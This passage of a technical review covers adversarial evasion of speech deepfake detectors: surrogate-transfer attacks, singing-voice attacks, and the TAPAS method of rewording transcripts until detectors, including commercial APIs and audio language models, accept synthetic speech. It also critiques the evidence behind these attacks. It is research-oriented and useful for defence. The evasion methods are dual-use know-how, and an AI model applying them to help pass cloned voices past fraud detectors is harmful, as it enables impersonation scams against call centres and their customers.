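| Grey-box | 92% | 54% |
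| Black-box | 94% | 84% |

If the accuracies refer only to spoofs, the attack success rates are about 73%, 41% and 11%. The fall may not be due only to the loss of access, because accuracy before the attack differs from row to row, so the three rows can't come from the same detector tested on the same clips. Farooq and colleagues also recorded drops from 91% to 46% on In-the-Wild and from 94% to 67% on WaveFake.

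### Singing voices and 24 hidden detectors

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of targets in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, a study of synthetic singing. They combined eight pretrained speech encoders with three kinds of detection layer to make 24 detectors. Their attacker built each clip using two surrogates and received no outputs from the targets.

Projected gradient descent often overfitted to the surrogates. Its success rate ranged from 10% to 75% and averaged 49% across the 24 targets. C&W, a stronger standard method, averaged 75.8% but reached only 27.5% against one detector.

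Liao and colleagues argue that such methods push a clip across one surrogate's boundary without removing the evidence of synthesis that other detectors use. Their attack instead uses two versions of an encoder, one from before it is trained to detect spoofs and one from after. The earlier version represents mostly the content and sound of the singing, and its final layer separates human from synthetic voices no better than chance. The later version also represents traces of synthesis. The attack tries to keep the clip close to its original position in the earlier version's representation while moving it away from its original position in the later version's. Before each change, it also takes a trial step in another direction so that it does not simply follow the surrogate's gradient.

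This raised the average success rate to 89.4%. The rate was above 90% against 18 of the 24 detectors and 55% against the most resistant one. Twenty listeners with a background in music compared altered and unaltered clips and marked about 75% of the pairs as indistinguishable.

Two features of the design could have made transfer easier. First, both surrogates used encoders that also appear among the targets. This seems to have mattered little, since success averages 91% on the six targets that share an encoder with a surrogate and 89% on the other eighteen. The second feature is a more serious concern. The threat model gives the attacker no access to the target's training data, but the surrogates and targets learned from the validation and training portions, respectively, of the same singing dataset, CtrSVDD. This is a version of the problem that Kassis and Hengartner raised.

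The researchers also tested the attack on vocals from songs generated by the commercial services Suno and Udio. Their results table shows success rates of 78% to 96%, depending on the encoder. The averages in their text don't match the table, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the attack clearly worked on music from outside the original dataset.

### How much the choice of surrogate matters

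Liao and colleagues found that attacks built on two surrogates with encoders from the same family succeeded only 57% of the time against a target from another family. Attacks built on two surrogates whose encoders had learned in different ways did better, and adding a third surrogate improved the results little.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied such effects far more systematically. Their 60 detectors classify face images, not speech, so the figures can't be applied to voice detectors. But no study of speech has compared surrogates on this scale.

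They trained one detector for every combination of six backbones (the main network), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. They then used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake images against each detector, and tested the results on all the others. One method, AutoAttack, combines several standard attacks. The other, CW-EOT, slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the image while searching for an alteration that fools the detector, so that the deception doesn't depend on exact positions.

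Both methods succeeded on more than 99% of images against the detector on which the attacks were built. Against the other detectors, AutoAttack averaged 7.2% and CW-EOT 19.5%, but success rates varied widely between surrogate-target pairs. The table shows how much higher the success rate was, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared a property, with their other recorded properties held equal.

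| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same set of manipulated images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Each property made transfer easier, but which one helped most depended on the attack. For AutoAttack, using the target's exact backbone helped most, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for CW-EOT. This may partly explain why speech researchers have reached different conclusions about architecture, since they used different attacks and often changed several detector properties at once.

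Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one altered version of an image would pass. The average was 96.4% of images across all surrogates, and 64.5% after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of its manipulated images.

These are upper limits on what an attacker with the same surrogates could achieve. Under the study's rules, each image had 60 candidate versions for most targets, and 80 for targets that had trained on every type of manipulation. An attacker couldn't tell which version would pass without sending them to the target, so the 64.5% applies to an attacker who can make dozens of queries per image. The study also didn't exclude surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which was the property that helped CW-EOT most.

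The detectors were not strong. On a mixture of all the manipulation types, they scored a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image only 75% of the time on average. Many of the fakes they caught may have been close to the threshold and therefore easy to push across it.

Still, the gap between 7% for an average surrogate and 64% for the best of many shows how much transfer can depend on the choice of surrogate. A vendor who tests a speech detector with one surrogate and sees little transfer has learned only about that pair of models, and another surrogate might do far better.

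### Copies trained on the target's answers

The attacks described so far use substitutes trained independently of the target. Attacks built on a copy of the target should in principle overfit less, because the copy learns the target's own decision boundary. There is little evidence for this in audio, and the clearest example concerns speaker identification (deciding which known person is speaking).

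Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Siamese Network based Timbre-reserved Black-box Adversarial Attack in Speaker Identification*, trained a substitute to imitate a speaker identification model treated as a black box. The training rewarded similar internal structure and a similar decision boundary. They then used the substitute to train a voice conversion system whose output was meant to sound like the intended speaker and deceive the original model. The best success rate was 55.4%, compared with 60.6% when they used the original model for training. A spoofing detector relies on different cues, however, and might be harder or easier to copy.

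Kamel and colleagues describe SiFMimicEvader, a 2025 attack on spoofing detectors that trains a "mimic" detector to approximate the target's behaviour. They report a success rate above 90% on RawNet2 and AASIST, and add that success depends on transferability. This figure is second-hand, from a summary table in their survey, so it deserves less weight than results with a known experimental design. The attack's practical value would depend on how many queries the mimic needed.

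### Choosing speech instead of altering it

An attacker can use a substitute detector to adjust a waveform in thousands of tiny steps. An attacker with a feature-based predictor has to generate ordinary synthetic speech and choose from it, so the results above don't show whether this selection attack would transfer.

*FoeGlass* (2026) comes closer. It uses in-context learning, in which a language model works from examples in its prompt, to find text-to-speech output that a detector fails to catch. The researchers played the clips found by attacking each detector to all the others. In almost every case, these clips passed more often than clips from a baseline search that had no information about any detector. Some synthetic speech therefore seems hard for many detectors to catch, even without added noise.

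The search in *FoeGlass* used a full detector to evaluate its clips, which provides much more information than a handful of engineered features. Its success also depended on the target's training data. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 resisted clips from the speech generator VITS better than other detectors did, and the paper attributes this to the VITS samples in that dataset.

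## The transcript experiments that supplied the data

The training data for the feature-based predictors came from the results of an attack, TAPAS (Transcript-to-Audio Perturbation Anti-Spoofing). Nguyen and colleagues designed it to test whether changing a few words of a transcript, while keeping its meaning, can alter the synthesised speech enough to make a detector accept it. The attacker does not edit the audio, so a clip that passes is ordinary text-to-speech output for a slightly different sentence.

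A detector receives only audio, so wording can influence it only through the sound. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that modern text-to-speech systems persistently get some sounds wrong, including nasals and obstruents (consonants such as "t" and "s", which block or narrow the flow of air). A sentence with fewer of these sounds might therefore give a detector fewer errors to detect. Delivery may matter too. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) reports that synthetic speech got lower spoof scores when its emotion changed partway through, even if the system generated the whole utterance in one piece. Neither result concerns word substitution directly, but both make the hypothesis more plausible.

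### What counts as a successful edit

Let T be the original transcript, G(T) the clip that a text-to-speech system makes from it, and F(x) the bona fide probability that the detector gives a clip x. The detector labels a clip bona fide if F(x) is above a threshold τ. An edited transcript T′ deceives the detector if

F(G(T)) ≤ τ, F(G(T′)) > τ and sim(T, T′) ≥ δ,

where sim measures how close two transcripts are in meaning and δ is the lowest similarity allowed. Linguistic sensitivity is the detector's tendency to change its label under such edits. Because G appears in the definition, the measure always describes a detector together with a particular synthetic voice.

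To find T′, the TAPAS program first estimates which words most influence the detector's score. It then tries substitutes for those words and keeps the ones that raise the bona fide score and pass checks on meaning and part of speech. Each trial requires a new clip, which the program submits to the target detector.

The search therefore queries the target throughout and uses no surrogate. It also needs scores, because labels alone would not show which substitutes helped.

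Nguyen and colleagues found substitute words using four programs that other researchers had written to attack text classifiers. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. TextFooler picks words with similar embeddings, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. BERT-Attack and BAE use the language model BERT to predict which words would fit in the original word's place.

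### The 108 experiments

The experiments used 1,439 English transcripts, averaging about 11 words each, and nine synthetic voices. Four voices came from Kokoro (one male and one female voice in each of two accents, American and British) and one came from F5. The other four imitated public figures. Nguyen and colleagues ran each of the four substitution programs on each voice against each of three detectors (RawNet2, CLAD and AASIST-2), for a total of 108 experiments.

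The researchers adjusted the open detectors before using them. Neural networks often contain layers that rescale their inputs using a stored mean and variance. The researchers replaced these stored values with ones measured on a small set of other clips, until the detector caught more than 90% of the spoofs. This fitted the detector to the synthetic speech in the experiments without changing its learned weights. They argue that retraining for every possible voice would be infeasible. The published version of a detector might be weaker against an attacker, as the results of Baroudi and colleagues on current voice clones suggest.

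The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four substitution programs.

| Voice | AASIST-2 | CLAD | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (imitation) | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Elon Musk (imitation) | 22 | 37 | 0 |
| Oprah Winfrey (imitation) | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| Taylor Swift (imitation) | 82 | 79 | 12 |
| F5, male | 62 | 92 | 22 |
| Kokoro, American woman | 65 | 67 | 76 |
| Kokoro, American man | 58 | 42 | 0 |
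| Kokoro, British woman | 67 | 36 | 38 |
| Kokoro, British man | 58 | 55 | 1 |

CLAD with the F5 voice has the highest average, 91.6%. Nine of the 27 detector-voice pairs average above 60%, and four average below 2%. The average for CLAD with the American man excludes one of the four programs because its row in the full results looks wrong. In that row, CLAD's original accuracy is 34%, compared with 99.8% in the other three rows for this voice, and the success rate is 100%. Including the row would raise the average from 42% to 57%.

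No detector was robust with every voice, and none of the voices was consistently safe or dangerous across detectors. RawNet2 resisted every attack that used Kokoro's American male voice, but three-quarters of the attacks that used Kokoro's American female voice succeeded. A vendor who tested RawNet2 with only the male voice would wrongly conclude that wording has no effect on it.

Part of this variation probably reflects how far the spoofs initially were from the detector's threshold. RawNet2 caught 100% of the American man's clips before the attack and 83.2% of the American woman's, so many of the woman's clips may have needed only a small change to pass as real. But the pattern is loose, since CLAD caught 98.3% of the American woman's clips before the attack and two-thirds of the attacks on them still succeeded.

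RawNet2's average attack success rate was only 19%, but it also mislabelled many genuine clips. On a separate benchmark, it labelled only 63% of them bona fide. AASIST-2 labelled 90.9% bona fide but had the highest average attack success rate of the three detectors, at 56%. A detector that tends to label clips "spoof" is harder to flip to "bona fide". High original accuracy also does not guarantee that a detector separates genuine from spoofed speech well. In a later threshold test, AASIST-2 had an equal error rate of 32.7% on genuine speech and unaltered Kokoro clips.

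### New words or repeated tries?

King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that there are many valid ways to say the same words, and that generative systems draw one of them at random. Two clips of one transcript can therefore sound different, and a detector may score them differently.

This complicates the explanation of TAPAS's success. A program that synthesises dozens of clips and keeps the best-scoring one would make some progress even if the choice of words had no effect. To separate the effect of word choice from that of repeated tries, a researcher could synthesise the original transcript as many times as TAPAS queries the detector and count how often at least one clip passes. The published success rates do not separate the two effects. Repeated tries were useless for the pairs with no successes, but they may have contributed to the successes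 in other pairs, by an unknown amount.

An attacker can use the clip that passed as it is, whichever cause was at work. The cause matters a great deal to someone training a predictor, because if two readings of the same sentence get different labels, no feature of the text can tell them apart. The predictor then has to rely on measurements of the audio.

### Two commercial detectors

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked two commercial products, which they call API-A and API-B. With voices from OpenAI's text-to-speech service, API-A's accuracy on spoofs fell from 95% to 32%, an attack success rate of about 66%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 100%, but its results table gives 95%.) The researchers did not adjust these products to the voices, so in this respect the test was closer to what an outside attacker would face.

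API-B's accuracy barely changed, but that is not a strong reason to recommend the product. It recognised only 28.1% of genuine clips in the benchmark described earlier. API-A also did poorly, recognising 63%.

In a simulated scam call with a cloned celebrity voice, the researchers made small wording changes to five lines. On all five, API-A's estimated probability that the speech was bona fide rose from below 1% to between 58% and 90%.

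These results show that the weakness extended beyond research models. But Nguyen and colleagues released the first version of their paper in May 2025, so the results are about eighteen months old, and commercial vendors can update a detector at any time without announcing it.

### What an attack costs

Attacks averaged 58 to 67 queries per transcript, depending on the text-to-speech system. Kokoro was the fastest, at 11 seconds per transcript, and OpenAI's service was the slowest, at 84 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues call this economical and practical for attackers, which is fair if the attacker can query the detector freely before using the clip.

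The query count is for one short sentence, so a script of 20 sentences would need more than 1,100 queries. A caller trying to get past a bank's detector cannot make dozens of attempts at each sentence during the call. The researchers had better access than most attackers would, because they could run the open detectors themselves and their industry partners let them use the commercial ones for free.

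The total number of queries across all the experiments is more relevant to the predictors. If every experiment covered all the transcripts, the 108 experiments included about 155,000 attacks and, at roughly 60 queries each, more than nine million queries. The predictors were a by-product of this direct access. An attacker might be able to train a predictor with less data, but the study doesn't show how little would be enough.

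### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Nguyen and colleagues measured similarity in meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the two transcripts, computed by a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder. The averages look high, from about 88% for TextFooler to 94% for PWWS. On their project page, they treat such scores as confirmation that the attacks keep the original meaning, but they also acknowledge that an attack can succeed when the new wording is slightly unnatural or ungrammatical.

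Research on text classifiers gives reason to doubt the scores. In *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), human judges rated substitutions made by the same four programs on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. Even for TextFooler, which did best, only 24% of the substitutions shown in context scored above 5. BAE received the lowest ratings, although it had the strictest requirement for sentence similarity.

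An edit that changes several words keeps its meaning only if every substitution does. If q is the chance that judges accept one substitution and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then the share of valid attacks is approximately

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

Hauser and colleagues used this formula to estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve meaning. The formula assumes that the substitutions are independent. They are not, but the researchers argue that the assumption leads them to underestimate the share of failures.

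The transcripts in TAPAS are shorter than many of the texts in that study, so an attack has fewer words to change. With q at 24%, a one-word edit would preserve a transcript's meaning about a quarter of the time, and a two-word edit about 6%. These estimates are rough because TAPAS applies its own checks to the substitutes.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reached a similar verdict on TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Human judges gave its edits an average of 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. When the researchers tightened the limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, the attack's success rate against text classifiers fell from over 80% to under 20%. This doesn't show how far TAPAS's success rate would fall, but applying the same adjustment to TAPAS would be a good test.

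*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better ratings from its own judges, 0.91 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results may differ because the judges were asked different questions. The TextFooler judges decided whether two passages were similar, and people readily call two long passages similar if only a few words differ. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word and asked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

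A synthetic clip is a spoof whatever it says, so a detector that accepts it is wrong even if the edits have turned the sentence into nonsense. Doubts about whether the edits preserve meaning therefore don't weaken TAPAS's evidence of detector errors. They would matter more for a text classifier, which is right to change its label if an edit turns a positive film review into a negative one. The doubts do weaken the case that a fraudster could use the edited speech, because a victim might notice odd wording. A fraudster also couldn't change the words if a system required a set phrase.

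Nguyen and colleagues list the absence of human listeners and the restriction to English among their limitations. They also did not test whether unusual wording makes detectors reject genuine speech, for example from non-native speakers or people who stutter. Such false rejections could be a more common problem for a call centre than attacks.

### A listening game and a test on audio language models

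Nguyen and Le presented a game built on the same idea in *TURING'S ECHO*, at the Interspeech conference in August 2025. A player rewrites a transcript, hears it spoken by Kokoro and sees AASIST-2's estimate of the probability that the speech is fake. The player competes against a program whose query limit sets the difficulty, and both are scored on lowering the estimate and staying close to the original meaning. In one example, changing roughly one word in ten lowered the estimate from 91.2% to 6.4%. The game could show whether people find wordings that fool the detector without an automated search, but Nguyen and Le presented it as a demonstration and gave no results from players.

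*SARA* later applied TAPAS to five audio language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. The researchers trained the models on ASVspoof 2019 to write reasons before giving a verdict. Attacks with TextFooler and Kokoro voices succeeded 61.7% of the time on average, compared with 47.4% for acoustic edits such as added noise or speed changes. Success rates varied widely between models, from 31.5% for Qwen2-Audio to 90% for Audio-Flamingo-3.

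The written reasons helped detect attacks. A classifier that used the models' reasons and confidence identified clips with altered wording with an F1 of 87.1%. However, a classifier of this kind trained on both types of attack scored only 53.7% on models that had learned from a different set of written reasons.

The attacks' success also depended on which set of reasons the researchers used for training. Qwen2-Audio generated the first set and Audio-Flamingo-3 the second. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the four models trained on both sets.

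| Model | Word edits, first set | Word edits, second set | Acoustic edits, first set | Acoustic edits, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 31.5 | 3.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Granite | 51.8 | 16.3 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Phi-4 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| Gemma | 82.8 | 93.1 | 49.1 | 85.7 |

With the second set, three of the four models became far more resistant to changes of wording, while acoustic edits worked about as well as before. Acoustic edits were now the more successful attack on those three, whereas changes of wording had been more successful on average with the first set. Gemma became easier to deceive with both kinds of attack, but its overall accuracy had fallen to 52.9%. Sensitivity to wording thus depends heavily on how a model was trained, and a success rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

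## The engineered features and how they relate to the detector's decisions

Nguyen and colleagues trained their predictors on up to 15 features. Five describe the edit to the transcript, seven describe the resulting change in sound, and three describe the detector. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to the results of the 108 experiments with open detectors to see which features are associated with a bona fide label.

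### Measuring the edit to the transcript

The share of words changed is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the transcript. Replacing two words in an 11-word sentence, the average length in the experiments, gives a share of 18%.

The readability feature is the edited transcript's Dale-Chall score minus the original's. The score rises with sentence length and with the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones. Swapping a word hardly changes sentence length, so the feature mostly measures whether the new words are less familiar.

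Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case Llama 3, predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of n words the probability p(i), given the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p(1) + … + ln p(n)) / n).

The original transcripts have an average perplexity of about 44, the same as if the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 44. The feature is again the difference in perplexity between the edited and original versions.

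Syntactic depth is the number of levels in the deepest branch of a sentence's grammatical tree. Nesting one clause inside another adds levels, while replacing one noun with another usually doesn't. The last linguistic feature is similarity in meaning, measured by the same Universal Sentence Encoder score that TAPAS uses to check its edits. The researchers left it out of the regression because it overlapped too much with the other features.

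### Measuring the change in sound

The spectrogram distance compares the original and edited clips, using spectrograms with frequencies spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The two clips rarely have the same length, so the program uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in a clip to several moments in the other. If d(i, j) is the difference between moment i of one clip and moment j of the other, the lowest total cost of aligning them up to that point is

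D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1).

Suppose a single number represents each moment of a clip, and the original clip is 1, 3, 4. An edited clip of 1, 3, 3, 4 holds the middle sound for longer, but its distance from the original is 0. A clip of 1, 5, 4 has the same length as the original but a distance of 2. The measure therefore ignores some changes in timing. A separate feature, the difference in duration, captures these.

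Phoneme perplexity measures how unpredictable a transcript's speech sounds are to a model that converts spelling to pronunciation. The original transcripts average 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, so nearly all the sounds are predictable to the model.

The other four acoustic features are changes in scores from an automatic quality rater. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025) defines the scores as production quality (technical quality), production complexity (how many components the audio scene has), content enjoyment (subjective quality) and content usefulness (how likely someone is to reuse the audio as source material). The two production scores are more objective than the other two, according to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), which describes a contest in predicting such ratings. In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues instead define the abbreviations for these four scores as clarity,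 continuity, pronunciation correctness and prosody quality. Those definitions don't fit the rater they used, so its production complexity score should not be read as a measure of pronunciation.

### Measuring the detector

Audio encoder similarity describes how tightly a detector's embeddings cluster for one synthetic voice. To compute it, the researchers collect the embeddings of the voice's clips, made from the original transcripts, and average them to get a centroid. They then take the cosine similarity between each embedding and the centroid, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and average the results. For N embeddings e(1), …, e(N) with centroid c,

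encoder similarity = (cos(e(1), c) + … + cos(e(N), c)) / N.

For example, the embeddings (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an average of (0.73, 0), which points along the first axis. Each embedding has length 1, so its cosine with that direction is its first coordinate. The cosines are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the encoder similarity is their mean, 0.73. A tighter set, (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), has an encoder similarity of 0.97.

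The encoder similarity calculation does not use genuine speech or the detector's threshold. A broken detector that gave every recording the same embedding would have a perfect similarity of 1.

The remaining two features are the detector's F1 scores for the spoof and bona fide labels on a separate benchmark. For a given detector and voice, all three model-level features are constant, so they can't explain why one edit passes and another fails.

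### Reading the regression

Logistic regression models the odds of an outcome, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here, the outcome is a bona fide label for an edited clip. With features x(1), …, x(k), the model is

ln(odds) = b(0) + b(1)x(1) + … + b(k)x(k).

Increasing one feature by one unit while holding the others fixed multiplies the odds by e raised to that feature's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0 leaves the odds unchanged.

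Nguyen and colleagues don't state the units, but they almost certainly rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation. The standard errors for the eight features lie between 0.007 and 0.010, and such similar values would be unlikely in raw units for quantities as different as perplexity and duration.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof F1 | 3.13 | 22.8 | below 0.001 |
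| Bona fide F1 | −2.59 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| Encoder similarity | −0.90 | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
| Share of words changed | −0.35 | 0.70 | below 0.001 |
| Spectrogram distance | 0.21 | 1.23 | below 0.001 |
| Change in perplexity | 0.08 | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Change in duration | 0.07 | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Change in content usefulness | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.001 |
| Change in content enjoyment | 0.05 | 1.06 | below 0.001 |
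| Change in readability | 0.04 | 1.04 | below 0.001 |
| Change in production quality | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.069 |
| Change in syntactic depth | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.077 |
| Change in phoneme perplexity | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.122 |
| Change in production complexity | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.264 |

Suppose an edited clip has a 50% chance of passing, or odds of 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in encoder similarity would lower the odds to 0.41 and the chance to 29%. Starting again from 50%, the same increase in the share of words changed would lower the chance to 41%. The same increase in spectrogram distance would raise it to 55%, and in perplexity, to only 52%.

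Four coefficients are not significant at the 5% level. Five others are significant but tiny. With up to about 155,000 edited clips, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. The p-values are also too low because the clips are not independent, with the same 1,439 transcripts recurring across experiments.

Spectrogram distance is related to attack success partly by construction. A detector that caught the original clip would also catch an edited clip with identical audio, so an edit has to change the sound to succeed. Larger changes should therefore succeed more often on average, but the coefficient doesn't show which changes matter.

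### Three detectors and two F1 scores

The regression included only three detectors, too few to show what makes a detector vulnerable. Taken literally, its largest coefficient means that a detector that is better at recognising spoofs is much easier to deceive. Nguyen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a detector's initial bias "translates directly into vulnerability", but this doesn't follow either.

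The F1 scores below come from the precision and recall that the researchers published (in per cent).

| Detector | Bona fide F1 | Spoof F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 73.8 | 72.4 |
| CLAD | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| AASIST-2 | 90.6 | 85.7 |

Spoof F1 and bona fide F1 have a correlation of 0.998. The coefficient for spoof F1 describes what happens when that score changes and bona fide F1 stays fixed, which almost never occurs among these detectors. Such overlap makes coefficients large, opposite in sign and unstable. The researchers dropped similarity in meaning to avoid this problem but kept both F1 scores, whose coefficients have standard errors of 0.159, about twenty times those of most other features.

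The opposing coefficients nearly cancel. If the researchers rescaled the scores and each detector contributed the same number of clips, the two terms together add roughly 0.8 to the log odds for AASIST-2 and subtract about 0.2 for RawNet2 and 0.5 for CLAD. These are ordinary differences between three detectors, and far smaller than one would expect from a coefficient of 3.13.

A regression with an intercept and two features can fit any three baselines exactly, provided the features aren't perfectly collinear. Each detector's release year and the number of letters in its name would therefore fit the data just as well. In this regression, the F1 scores only distinguish one detector from another. They might predict vulnerability in general, but testing that would take dozens of detectors.

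### How much encoder similarity explains

Encoder similarity is more likely to be informative, since it varies between voices as well as detectors. But with three detectors and nine voices, it has at most 27 distinct values, however many clips the regression includes. Its standard error of 0.011 was calculated as if every clip gave independent evidence about the feature, so the true uncertainty must be much greater.

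The direction of the effect is plausible. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the attack success rate drops sharply as encoder similarity approaches 100%, and that the pairs in which attacks almost never succeeded have nearly perfect similarity. They interpret a tight cluster as a sign that the detector recognises all the clips as one voice. (Elsewhere they describe high similarity as agreement between the encoders of the detector and the text-to-speech system, but the formula uses only the detector's embeddings.)

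The experimental set-up suggests a simpler explanation. Because the researchers had adjusted the detectors to the synthetic voices, most of a voice's clips began on the spoof side of the threshold. If those clips also form a tight cluster, few of them lie near the threshold, and a clip with new wording will probably land in the same cluster. If an equally tight cluster had been on the bona fide side, nearly every clip would have passed, so high encoder similarity is reassuring only when the detector already catches the voice.

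High encoder similarity may also come from the wrong cue. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that the distribution of voices in the ASVspoof 5 training data creates an accidental link between speaker identity and the correct label, which detectors may exploit. If a detector had learned to treat one person's voice as a sign of spoofing, it would cluster that voice tightly and its decisions would change little with the wording, but it might also reject the real person. Most open detectors were not trained on ASVspoof 5, and nobody has shown that this happened in the TAPAS experiments. Still, a vendor who measures high encoder similarity should check that the detector accepts genuine recordings of the same speaker before treating the similarity as a strength.

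### Why changing more words goes with failure

The share of words changed has a negative coefficient. This is more likely because failed attacks go on for longer, and so change more words, than because small edits deceive detectors better than large ones.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* describes TextFooler as replacing important words one after another until the classifier's label changes. According to the documentation of the *search methods* in TextAttack, the toolkit that Nguyen and colleagues adapted, a search likewise ends when it reaches its goal or runs out of options. A search can thus stop after one word if it succeeds, but works through the rest of the sentence if it keeps failing.

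An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose each replacement gives a clip a 30% chance of passing, and the program gives up after three. Of 100 transcripts, 30 pass after one replacement, 21 after two and about 15 after three, while 34 fail. Every clip with one or two changed words has passed, compared with 30% of those with three. A regression would therefore show a strong negative effect of the number of changed words, even though each replacement gave the clip another chance to pass.

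The published similarity scores fit this interpretation. For RawNet2, the edited transcripts averaged 88.2% similarity to the originals with Kokoro's American male voice, where every attack failed, and 93.3% with the American female voice, where most succeeded. The pattern was the same for CLAD, with 90.5% for the Oprah Winfrey imitation, where attacks almost never worked, and 94.6% for the F5 voice, where they nearly always did. The edits in failed searches apparently changed the meaning more, which would be expected if they replaced more words.

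A fair test would fix the number of replacements in advance and choose the words at random. Nguyen and colleagues did something close to this in a preliminary check, replacing one random word with a synonym in each of the 1,439 transcripts. AASIST-2 then mislabelled up to 5.7% of the clips. Repeating the check with two, three and four random replacements would show whether larger edits cause the detector to mislabel more clips or fewer.

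### Complexity and the training data

The coefficients for perplexity and readability are both positive, so edited clips with harder wording passed slightly more often. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because the transcripts of spoofs and genuine clips differ in ASVspoof 2019. In its training data, spoof transcripts have an average perplexity of 161, compared with 133 for genuine speech, and are slightly harder to read.

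A detector that had learned this difference would treat complex wording as a sign of spoofing, so harder words would lower the chance of a bona fide label. The difference therefore doesn't straightforwardly explain the two positive coefficients, though it may still affect detectors less directly. Detectors also remained vulnerable after the researchers retrained them on matched transcripts.

### The access each feature needs

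An attacker can compute the linguistic and acoustic features without contacting the target. The model-level features, which have the three largest coefficients, need more.

| Features | What the attacker needs | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| All five linguistic features | Both transcripts and public language tools | None |
| All seven acoustic features | Both clips and public audio tools | None |
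| Encoder similarity | The detector's embeddings for many clips of the voice | Its parameters, or a service that returns embeddings |
| Spoof and bona fide F1 | A test set with known labels, including genuine speech | Labels from queries |

An attacker cannot measure encoder similarity when a commercial service returns only a score or a label. The attacker could substitute embeddings from a public speech encoder, but the study does not estimate how well this would work, because all its regression data came from open detectors whose embeddings the researchers could extract.

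The F1 scores are easier to obtain than encoder similarity. Anyone who can submit a few hundred labelled clips can estimate the scores, and a published benchmark may already contain them. A buyer would have to ask the vendor for encoder similarity. Nguyen and colleagues point out that model-level features are available before any attack and could help people choose a more robust detector.

### Planting a cue instead of looking for one

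Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) also used regression on detector scores, but in a way that allows firmer conclusions. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, they deliberately added cues such as MP3 compression, white noise and a change in loudness to ASVspoof 2019 and measured how three detectors responded. In some experiments, the same class of clips carried the cue in training and testing, while in others the cue switched classes between training and testing.

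The oldest of the detectors, a statistical model of the sound's spectrum, had an equal error rate of 7.92% on the unaltered data. When only one class was MP3-compressed, and it was the same class in training and testing, the rate fell to zero. When one class was compressed in training and the other in testing, the rate rose to between 98% and 100%, far worse than guessing, because the detector had learned to judge clips by their compression. Changes in loudness had little effect, with rates between 7.6% and 9.0%.

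Shim and colleagues then modelled the score of each clip as

score = m + d·y + b(1)·u + b(2)·v + random variation,

where m is the average score, y is the true class and d is the difference between the classes. The variables u and v are 0 if the test clip had the same treatment as the bona fide or spoofed training clips, respectively, and 1 if it did not. For a light version of AASIST, the estimated effect of such a mismatch was 0.60 standard deviations of the score for noise, 0.38 for compression and 0.01 for loudness.

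These coefficients support causal claims because the researchers chose which clips to compress independently of the detector's answers. In TAPAS, by contrast, the search queries the detector before every replacement, so the share of words changed is partly a result of the decisions that the regression is used to explain. Because the planted cues are artificial, they show that a detector can learn to rely on compression, but not that detectors trained on the ordinary data do.

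Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, looked for cues already in the data. They trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019, altered only the test clips and recorded the increase in a weighted error cost. Adding four seconds of silence to the end of each spoof raised one detector's cost about 45-fold, from 0.004 to nearly 0.2. Silence at the beginning raised it even more, but that test is harder to interpret because the detector takes about four seconds of audio. If it cuts its input in the usual way, the added silence pushes out almost all the speech.

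For a detector whose training included clips with the silence trimmed, silence at the end raised the cost by only 39%. Rubio and colleagues conclude that such training removes the reliance on silence. However, this detector's cost was much higher to begin with, at 0.203, and the alteration raised it to about 0.28, so even then it did worse than the first detector.

### What the features leave out

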